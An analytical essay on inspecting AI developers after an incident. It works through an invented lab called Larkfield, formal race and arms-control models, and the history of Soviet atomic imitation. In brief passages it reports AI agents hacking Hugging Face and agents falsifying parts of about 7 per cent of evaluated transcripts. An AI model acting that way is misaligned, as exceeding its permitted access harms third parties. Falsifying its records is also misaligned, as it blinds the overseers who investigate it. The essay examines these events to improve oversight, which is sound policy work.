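# Inspecting AI development after an incident, and whether inspection can work without disclosure

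## What inspection and disclosure would have to achieve

Post-incident inspection of AI development is an examination by outsiders of how a company or state built an AI system, prompted by an event such as an accident, a product launch or a leak. The outsiders usually want to know what the system can do, how it gained those abilities, and whether its developer has it under control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear facilities for decades, but the practice is new in AI. An early example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers wrote it after six days at OpenAI, whose AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

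The records needed to answer outsiders' questions also contain the developer's trade secrets, which a rival can use to build the same thing. This raises two questions. The first is whether inspectors can establish the facts without exposing the developer's methods to rivals or the public. The second is whether inspection or disclosure slows down rivals who have heard what the developer achieved and want to do the same.

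### An invented case

Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer. In an internal test, one of its unreleased models forges payment orders, and a copy of a bank clearing system accepts them. No money moves, but nobody outside Larkfield thought a model could do this unaided. A contractor tells a journalist, and by the next evening two competing companies and several governments know that it happened, but not how often the model succeeds, how much help it had, how Larkfield trained it, or whether Larkfield has restricted access to it.

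This is a *capability revelation*, meaning an incident, launch, leak or demonstration that shows outsiders an AI system can do something they did not know was feasible. Capability revelations can happen because companies have models they have not shown to anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of competing AI firms, includes a lag between what a firm has internally and what its rivals can observe. The contractor eliminated this lag for Larkfield, at least for one fact.

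A single fact can be very useful to a rival. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes the risk of spreading detailed data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, from the risk of spreading a bare idea, and notes that showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in repeating it. Larkfield's rivals now know that money spent on this problem need not be wasted.

The next fear is an *imitation race*, in which rivals hurry to reproduce the revealed capability and take less care than they otherwise would. A rival that repeats Larkfield's work at its own usual pace, with its usual tests, is imitating but not racing. States face the same pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how a state that demonstrates a new capability puts pressure on its rivals to match it. It gives the example of drones in Ukraine, after which militaries elsewhere moved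 money into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test.

### Who learns what

*Verification* is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another has told the truth or kept a commitment. Writers on AI treaties tend to use the word more narrowly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the ways states assess each other's compliance with an agreement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) also starts from agreed rules. After an incident, there may be no such agreement. Larkfield has broken no treaty, but it has stated that the model is contained, and other people want to know whether that is true.

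*Inspection* is verification through access to places, machines, records or people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from methods that work without the host's consent, such as satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers. In that paper, inspecting an AI developer consists of interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly a review of code. Larkfield more or less requires this kind of inspection, because its data centre looks the same from orbit as it did the week before.

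*Disclosure* is passing on information, and the word is close to useless until one says to whom and what. Larkfield could tell an inspector, a rival (company or government) or the public. It could tell them that the capability exists, how strong it is, what the evidence for it is, or by what method Larkfield produced it. That makes twelve cells:

| | That it exists | How strong it is | The evidence | The method |
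|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspector** | Knew from the leak | Test results in full | Records and interviews, in confidence | As much as the agreed question needs |
| **Rival** | Knew from the leak | The agreed answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Public** | Knew from the leak | The agreed answer | Nothing | Nothing |

People who say "inspection without disclosure" may fill in this grid quite differently. A company's lawyer may mean that the method column stays empty, and not care much about the rest. A diplomat may mean that governments learn everything but the press learns nothing. A cryptographer may mean, more strictly than either, that even the inspector learns only a yes or a no. From here on, the phrase has the meaning shown in the table, where the inspector may learn more than rivals and the public, who learn only the answer to a question that the inspector and host agreed on beforehand.

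A middle course between full disclosure and "trust-me" assertions seems possible, since at least one inspector has already seen more than it could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty into the public version. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a proposal for automated auditing, describes full disclosure and "trust-me" assertions as the only choices auditors now have, which seems too stark. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets a harder test, in which an ideal scheme would show that the other side is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. This is hard because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to harm the inspected party.

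Even the middle course discloses something. Suppose the agreed question is "Can the model forge payment orders without human help in more than half of its attempts?" If the answer is yes, every rival learns how strong the capability is, which the leak did not reveal. So when the parties word the question, they are deciding what to disclose before they know the answer. Two of the rows also depend on each other, because rivals can see whatever is made public and so always know at least as much as the public does. And if a rival government supplies the inspector, the first two rows may merge, unless something stops the inspector from reporting home.

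(The forgery trick itself sits a little outside the grid. The makers of the clearing system need it at once, to repair the hole, and a rival who had it would still not know how Larkfield trained the model.)

### What there is to count, and what there is to copy

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. In a *training run*, hundreds or thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights slightly at each step. During the run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished weights, called *checkpoints*. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the whole record of a run (its data, settings and checkpoints) a "training transcript". "Transcript" on its own more often means the record of a finished model's work on one task, including its actions and written reasoning. *Logs* record what ran on which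 machine, and when.

An inspector can count computing power, or compute. It is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation, and Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 of them. Harack and colleagues point out that compute is a physical asset and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI. Chips have serial numbers. They also draw electricity, so an inspector can roughly estimate how many operations a data centre performed from how much power it used.

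Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would have to check to detect a large training run. In his design, which nobody had installed, each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory about once every ten days, at random moments. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a thirty-day run of about 10^25 operations would occupy nearly 4 per cent of them, and about 95 per cent of those would hold a snapshot by the end. An inspector who checks one chip at random would therefore have a probability of about 0.036 of finding a trace of the run. The probability of missing it after checking *s* chips is (1 − 0.036)^*s*, which falls to one in ten at about *s* = 62. Shavit estimates that a year of such checks would require 771 chips, fewer than one in a hundred of the owner's total.

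*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared uses of compute were what the developer claims and checking that there were no undeclared ones. Counting works well for the second task. It could show that Larkfield did not secretly train a larger version of the model. But it reveals almost nothing about why the model learned to forge payment orders because, as Shavit says, training for a good purpose and training for a criminal one use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

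A rival could copy code, data or weights. Losing the weights would be worst, since whoever has them has the capability without training anything. Shavit notes that people can copy finished weights undetectably and run them on far more modest hardware than training demands. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if a company or state gets far ahead, competitors can catch up by stealing its weights, provided that they have the skill to use and improve them. A late checkpoint is almost as useful to a rival as the finished weights, and a training transcript shows how to train the model.

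Transcripts of the model at work are sensitive too, though less obviously, because another developer could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said there is strong evidence that Chinese AI companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models. A distiller normally gets these outputs by querying the model. Nobody outside Larkfield can query its model, so the inspector's transcripts would be more valuable to a thief than similar transcripts from a public product.

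Counting chips and measuring electricity use is easy and reveals little to a rival, but it does not explain the incident. The weights, the training transcript and the test records might explain it, but a rival could use all of them.

### Arriving after the fact

Most proposals for inspecting AI call for scheduled or random inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise visits to data centres as feasible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends standing checks to pick up signs of a violation, followed by an investigation wherever there is reason to suspect one. Larkfield's inspectors are carrying out the follow-up investigation without any earlier standing checks to draw on.

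The inspectors come because of a story that everybody has read, so their visit is no surprise, and Larkfield has had days to think about what they will ask. A routine inspector asks whether anyone has exceeded a limit, but after an incident people want to know what happened, why, and whether it could happen again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says such an investigation should settle, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether one can trace the behaviour to particular training runs.

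How much of the method column the inspectors must see depends on the cause, which nobody knows at the start. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into those in the system (training data, learning methods), those in the context (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and errors in the agent's own reasoning. If somebody at Larkfield left a signing key in the test environment, the inspectors can learn that from the logs without examining the training. If the skill came from a new training technique, the explanation is itself the trade secret. The developer may not know the cause either. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

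Evidence goes missing between an incident and its inspection. Engineers are right to shut down machines and change settings to stop a misbehaving system, but doing so alters the evidence. The system may also have interfered with the record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases cannot replace these records, because companies contribute voluntarily and usually leave out anything sensitive, such as the agent's reasoning.

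Larkfield's inspectors also lack a baseline. An IAEA inspector compares what is in the store with what the state declared earlier, but Larkfield declared nothing, so its inspectors can only compare its present account with its present records. Shavit's design relies on a modest remedy, which Larkfield would have had to start using before the incident. A *hash* is a short string that a computer derives from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. If Larkfield had lodged a hash of each checkpoint with a third party every week, the inspectors could tell whether the checkpoint on the screen is the one from March, and the third party would never have held any weights.

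Governments and the public will want answers while an investigation is still under way. In a commentary on compulsory incident reporting, the Institute for Law & AI points to the large gap between what companies and governments understand about the technology, and argues that both governments and the public have an interest in learning about high-risk events. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries that release basic facts sooner. An early answer meets the demand for information but commits the inspectors before they have seen most of the evidence.

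### Why the two questions come apart

Suppose the inspectors establish that the model did what the contractor said, that it did so unaided, and that no copy has left the building. Suppose also that nothing about the method gets out. The rivals may still race, because they were set off by learning that what the model did is possible, which they knew before the inspection. The inspection may even spur them on, since it confirms a journalist's story. Bostrom also warned that secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

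An inspection could also fail to protect confidential information and still end the rush. Suppose careless inspectors let Larkfield's training recipe leak, together with proof that the forgery worked only because of the stray signing key. The rush might still end, because few companies will hurry to copy a result they know was a fluke.

The argument that inspection slows a race rests more on trust than on secrecy. Shavit observes that rivals who would all prefer to test more may have no way to see whether the others are being equally cautious. An inspector could give them that information. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a race model in which transparency is "double-edged" because a firm that can quickly detect when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. In that model, both may keep going at middling levels of trust.

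The rivals may also have been working as fast as they could already. If so, the leak changed what they work on but hardly changed their speed, and an inspection could remove little extra haste. To tell whether inspectors had slowed Larkfield's rivals, one would need to know how fast those rivals were moving before the leak, how carefully they were testing, and what they would have done without an inspection. That is harder to establish than a leak of the method, which leaves traces one can look for.

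## What models of races and arms control predict

In a formal model, a researcher can specify what each rival wants and knows, work out what each would do, and then change only what they know. Nobody can make the same comparison after a real incident, because the weeks that follow can't be repeated without inspectors. Several formal models are relevant to Larkfield, but their results differ on whether rivals behave more safely when they know more.

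### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7, and loses to a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent, even though the more careful team was also more capable.

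A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point in the race by dropping its precautions, so skill usually decides the winner when the maximum µ is large, and corner-cutting usually does when µ is small.

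For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

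If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. For two teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1), that is half of each team's capability. More capable teams therefore take more care than weaker ones. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak.

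If every team has full information, only the first team's lead over the second matters. The leader sets its safety level at that lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety further. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, however capable it is.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

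| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In the top row, knowing rivals' strength increases the danger because two strong teams may still be close together, whereas with private knowledge the danger arises only when both are weak. In the middle row, every team is weak and would take risks anyway, so it helps if a leader can see that it has room to be careful. With five bitter rivals, knowing each other's strength makes little difference.

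After an incident, rivals cannot return to the first column. An inspection can move them from the second column towards the third, and whether that is good or bad depends on enmity and on µ. The model fits Larkfield only loosely, because rivals learned about Larkfield from the leak while Larkfield learned nothing about them, whereas in the model either everybody can see or nobody can. Teams in the model also cannot observe each other's *safety* levels, which are much of what an inspector would report. A reader commenting in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, questions the assumption that safety only slows a team down, since developers may need some of it for their systems to work at all.

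### When luck decides

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They keep capability, safety and enmity, cut the field to two states, and let in luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

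where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit the leader always wins, and the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Whether openness is safer than secrecy now depends on *m*. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below. The reason is that two states that know they are nearly level can each turn a coin-toss into a likely win by giving up a little safety, provided that small leads decide the race. If luck matters more, the same sacrifice buys little and both soon return to being careful. A weak state that can't see its rival cuts corners because it expects to be behind, and a bit more luck does not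 do much to change its mind. (Here too, states that know nothing, even about themselves, are never in more danger than states with private knowledge.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a line of research or in a new field, and high near the finish or when a technology is a new version of an old one. If so, Larkfield's leak may have raised *m*, since rivals now expect effort on this problem to pay off. That would push them towards the range where seeing how close they are is dangerous, at the same time as everyone is demanding that information. This is an inference, not a result of the model, in which *m* is fixed and known to both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues list a changing *m* among future extensions.

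The paper does give one reason to want inspectors. The United States sped up its missile programme in the late 1950s partly because of Soviet boasts that it could not check, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper suggests that credible Soviet figures might have prevented the build-up. But it offers only one historical case for each combination of public or private knowledge and large or small gap, so the cases illustrate the model rather than test it. Its only measure of *m* is how certain the people involved sounded.

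In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits an imitation race poorly, because the developer that revealed the capability has already won and the worry is about those who follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues also analyze a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Both sides then invest less in safety, because their own precautions don't fully protect them.

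In two related models, the size of the gap between rivals matters in other ways. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that a leader can sometimes get a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return, but when the rewards of leading are high, this works only for some sizes of gap. So if rivals learn from an inspection how far behind they are, the news may discourage some from racing and encourage others.

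### Seeing enough without showing too much

Larkfield's rivals might offer to hold back if Larkfield does, and would then want to check. States have tried this with weapons, but not often. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that puzzling, because arming is expensive (about 2.2 per cent of the world's output went to militaries in 2016) and two states could in principle agree on whatever settlement an arms race would have led to, and keep the money. Their explanation goes like this:

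1. A deal not to arm saves money, which the two sides can share.
2. A state that has agreed not to arm may do so secretly. It will keep its word only if the other side is likely enough to catch it and end the deal. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency requirement*.
3. Sometimes spies and satellites meet the minimum without anyone's permission, and then the two sides can make a deal with no inspections.
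4. Otherwise the state has to let inspectors in. While they look for forbidden weapons they also see other things, such as how a base is guarded or how low the stocks of ammunition are, and the other side could use these in a war or a new arms race.
5. Beyond some level of openness, the other side would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum, the *security requirement*.
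6. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The minimum comes from an inequality. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *k* its cost per period, *G* what success would be worth compared with being punished, *S* the savings from the deal, and δ the weight that each side puts on the next period compared with this one. If monitoring catches a secret programme with probability τ, the state stays honest when

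δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the deal ends if the programme succeeds (everyone then sees the weapon) or if monitoring catches it first. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of *k* = 2, *G* = 100, *S* = 20 and δ = 0.9, τ must be at least 0.32 if the programme has a one-in-ten chance of success per period, and at least 0.86 if that chance doubles.

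The faster a violator benefits from cheating, the more an inspector has to see. Wasil and colleagues likewise want AI verification to give reliable warning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. That standard is hard to meet if the violation is copying a file of model weights.

The maximum depends on what other secrets the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which might take them into many military bases. An AI developer can be in a worse position than either, since the information inspectors need may itself be the secret. The gap between the minimum and the maximum should be wide if Larkfield's inspectors only have to count chips, but there may be no gap if they have to explain how the model learned to forge payment orders.

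Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be available, however great the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring were imperfect. By contrast, Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to upset the order that the United States wants to stabilise. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Coe and Vaynman's answer is that hostile aims don't matter if cheating is sure to be caught, because even enemies save the cost of arming.

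That answer is less convincing for AI. In the model, a state that gives up arming loses only some of its bargaining power, and the other side can compensate it for that. A company that gives up an AI model also loses a product. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for technologies in general, where states want to limit military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones.

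Coe and Vaynman support their theory with documents on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming would have stopped without the trade-off. The documents are better evidence. They show, for example, that in 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low.

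In principle, a third-party monitor could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host has complied. This is the most promising option for Larkfield's purposes, but Coe and Vaynman warn that one side may fear the monitor is biased and will keep quiet about cheating, while the other may fear that its adversary will infiltrate the monitor's staff, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Better instruments can also help, such as the sensor that American negotiators devised in the 1980s to tell banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

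Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful than Coe and Vaynman. He argues that with enough preparation, including private and secure ways of checking AI chips, secrecy concerns would be no worse than those that states managed to live with in nuclear arms control. But he is discussing rules on large training runs, not how to explain an incident. He also warns that weak verification fails to deter cheating and may tempt honest parties to break the rules before others do.

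### When looking makes things worse

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes a situation in which inspections lead a weak country to arm. A strong country suspects a weak one of having dangerous weapons. The weak country can pay to try to build some, and can then admit inspectors or refuse them. The strong country then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack; a hawk, who does; or an opportunist, who would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one, unless he thought its leader reckless. The weak country doesn't know which kind of leader it faces.

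Suppose the weak country loses 100 if it is attacked, or 50 if it is attacked while armed, and the strong country's leader is a dove with probability 0.5, an opportunist with probability 0.4 and a hawk with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the small chance that the weak country's leader is reckless. With inspections, an unarmed country loses 50 on average, because both opportunists and hawks attack it. An armed country loses 5 on average, because only hawks attack it, so a weapon is worth 45. Without inspections, nobody can see the weapon, so it doesn't deter an attack. It only halves the loss from one, which makes it worth at most 25. If a working weapon costs 30, the weak country builds one only if it expects inspections.

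Doubt about whether a weak country is armed can take the place of weapons. It doesn't help if the country wouldn't arm even under inspection, or would be almost as likely to arm without inspection. Doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. In the model, opportunists want inspections because only their decision depends on whether the weak country is armed. Hawks and doves already know what they will do and would prefer the weak country not to arm. Similarly, an AI lab whose rivals overrate it may be content to stay behind, and an inspection that exposed its weakness could push it to catch up. But the analogy holds only if the lab has something to fear from looking weak.

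The two pairs of theorists explain Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors differently. Baliga and Sjöström point out that he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought that would embolden his enemies. Coe and Vaynman think he feared that inspectors in his palaces would help the United States to overthrow him, and they say that no evidence supports the usual story that he was bluffing Iran. Inspection without disclosure, with an inspector trusted to report only whether Iraq had the weapons, might have solved the problem if Coe and Vaynman are right, but would have been no use if Baliga and Sjöström are, because Saddam wanted to hide that Iraq had none.

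Publishing what an inspector finds has its own risks. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations often weakens a rule, contrary to the usual assumption, because others learn how common cheating is and find the violation more threatening. In slides from 2014, they started from research in sociology and criminology suggesting that information about crime or drug use can lead more people to commit crimes or use drugs.

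As an AI example, suppose five labs share a testing standard, and each will follow it as long as it believes that no more than one other lab is cheating. If two labs cheat in secret, the other three keep testing, but they stop once an inspector publishes the violations. Carnegie and Carson's evidence is about nuclear proliferation, where a neighbour's violation can be a direct threat, and companies may be easier to shame because they have to worry about customers and courts. Still, an inspector's finding can set off a race even if it reveals no methods.

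Carnegie and Carson also argue that enforcers who understand the danger publicise violations selectively. But an inspectorate known to keep some violations quiet will find it harder to convince anyone when it reports finding none.

### A worked example

In the race models somebody always wins, so there is no room for the news that started all this, which was that the thing could be done at all. A simple rule brings it back. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a rival imitates if

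(probability that the capability is feasible) × (gain from matching it) > cost,

and that a rival who imitates does so in a hurry.

| | Probability | Gain | Expected gain | Cost | Does the rival race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 30 | No |
| After the leak | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| Inspectors credibly show that the leader has halted | 0.9 | 25 | 22.5 | 30 | No |
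| The same, but some of the method gets out | 0.9 | 25 | 22.5 | 15 | Yes |

The inspection leaves the probability at 0.9 but lowers the rival's gain from racing, because much of that gain came from not being left behind and the leader has now halted. The expected gain falls to 22.5, which is less than the cost, so the race stops. If some of the method then leaks and halves the rival's cost, the race resumes. A leak has this effect only if it saves the rival more than a quarter of the original cost.

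The rival must find the halt credible to stay out of the race. If the rival thinks the halt is genuine with probability *q*, its expected gain from racing is 25*q* + 100(1 − *q*), and it stays out only if *q* is above about 0.89. A rival who is 85 per cent sure still races. An inspector who shows less of the evidence protects the method but may leave the rival unconvinced.

The least certain number is the gain of 25. If whoever finishes first takes most of the prize, and Larkfield has stopped short of a finished product, then its halt leaves the prize unclaimed and the gain may rise. At a gain of 120, the rival compares 108 with 30 and races harder than before. Whether a verified halt calms rivals or encourages them to race therefore depends on whether they were mostly afraid of falling behind or mostly hoping to win.

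The rule also leaves out how careful an imitator will be, which Armstrong and colleagues do model. In their public-knowledge case, the danger is greatest when the top two teams are close. A leaked method would probably bring rivals closer together as well as add more of them, so it may do more harm than the last row of the table suggests.

### What the models leave out

| | Who takes part | What being first is worth | What enforces a deal |
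|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of equally hostile teams | The full prize; losers get less as enmity rises | There are no deals |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | The same | There are no deals |
| Coe and Vaynman | Two states, one of which may arm | Nothing in itself; arms improve a bargaining position | The other state, by ending the deal, arming or attacking |
| Baliga and Sjöström | One strong state and one weak one | Nothing | Nothing; the strong state cannot bind itself not to attack |

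Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm. But none of the four models includes several rivals who can also make agreements, which is roughly the situation of the leading AI companies. Verification also gets harder as the number of parties grows. If five labs agree to halt and each is 90 per cent sure that each of the others has halted, it can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four have (0.9 to the fourth power, treating the doubts as independent).

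The race models also assume that rivals simply have or lack knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future models let states choose to disclose or to spy. They also note that where agreements are possible, information can also be used differently, to let each side make its own restraint depend on the other's. Shavit intended inspectors to provide information for this purpose, but neither race model can predict how well that would work.

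Theory also cannot settle which of these models a real incident resembles. That depends on how decisive the race is, how hostile the rivals are and how much of the gain is defensive, and nobody has measured any of these for AI companies. Even a perfect model of rational rivals would not show whether frightened executives or ministers calculate before they act.

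## Imitation after the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik

Between 1939 and 1961, American and Soviet leaders several times learned, or wrongly believed, that an enemy could build something new. Declassified papers now show fairly well what the Americans did next, but Soviet papers show less about the Soviet response.

### Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic project was already under way in August 1945. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had run a small uranium laboratory in Moscow since 1943, and Soviet spies had been reporting since at least 1941. *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (1992), a Russian collection edited by V. P. Visgin, includes intelligence papers from that year onward.

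The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin's government created a Special Committee under his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and gave it priority for labour and materials. Kurchatov's first reactor started up in December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. In the meantime Kurchatov's group learned about the American bomb from the Hiroshima explosion, an official American report and spies.

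The explosion proved that a bomb would work. That probably mattered more to Stalin than to Kurchatov, who had read the stolen reports. Stalin controlled the money and had given the project little before Hiroshima.

When the atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima, Britain was holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with hidden microphones. They heard the news but had very little other information about the bomb. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, and guessed that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. On 14 August he gave the others a lecture that got the basic physics roughly right and put the amount at a small fraction of that. Knowing that somebody had built a bomb, along with whatever the newspapers added, helped a good theorist correct himself in about a week, but it would not have given him a plant to enrich uranium.

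*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report on the American bomb project, came out on 12 August 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had asked the physicist Henry Smyth to prepare it. Smyth wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens. A Russian translation soon made the report available to Soviet engineers and scientists too. Groves let Smyth describe which methods of making bomb material had worked, and roughly how, but kept back the engineering details. Some critics thought he withheld the wrong information, because anyone who knows which methods work will figure out the details while pursuing them.

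Soviet readers studied the report closely. The first edition mentioned that some fission products had "poisoned" the reactors at Hanford, meaning they absorbed so many neutrons that the reactors nearly failed to run. The editors cut this sentence from the second edition a month later. The Russian translators worked mainly from the second edition, but their version includes the sentence. The cut may have drawn their attention to it, which would fit Bostrom's warning about secrecy, but they may also just have owned another copy, since the British edition of 1945 kept the sentence too.

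Spies gave the Soviet Union information that Groves had withheld. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* hypothesizes that Soviet intelligence sought particular essentials, including the methods of enriching uranium, and that Kurchatov himself prepared the questioning of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. If so, the spies already assumed that a bomb was possible and were trying to learn how to build one.

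The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Kurchatov estimated that the uranium Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 saved about a year. There is no agreed figure for how much time the explosion or the Smyth Report saved.

| Source of help | When | What it supplied | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion | 6 August 1945 | Proof that a bomb works, and a reason to pay for one | No agreed figure |
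| The Smyth Report | 12 August 1945 | Which production methods had worked | No agreed figure |
| Espionage | From 1941 | Designs and measurements | Roughly two or three years |
| German uranium | 1945 | Fuel for the first reactor | About a year |

These years can't be added together, because Kurchatov could use the Smyth Report to check whether the stolen papers were disinformation, and neither source would have been much use to him without uranium.

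In their hurry, the Soviet managers put the proven American design ahead of a lighter and more powerful one of their own, which they did not test until 1951. From 1949 their plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the river Techa, where villagers downstream got their water. These look like the effects of an imitation race, though nobody knows how careful Beria would have been without one.

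### The test that might have waited

The United States responded to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 by setting out to build a hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet shown to be possible. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear weapon, uses an atomic explosion to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They nodded, and he said that the United States had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, later a presidential adviser, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

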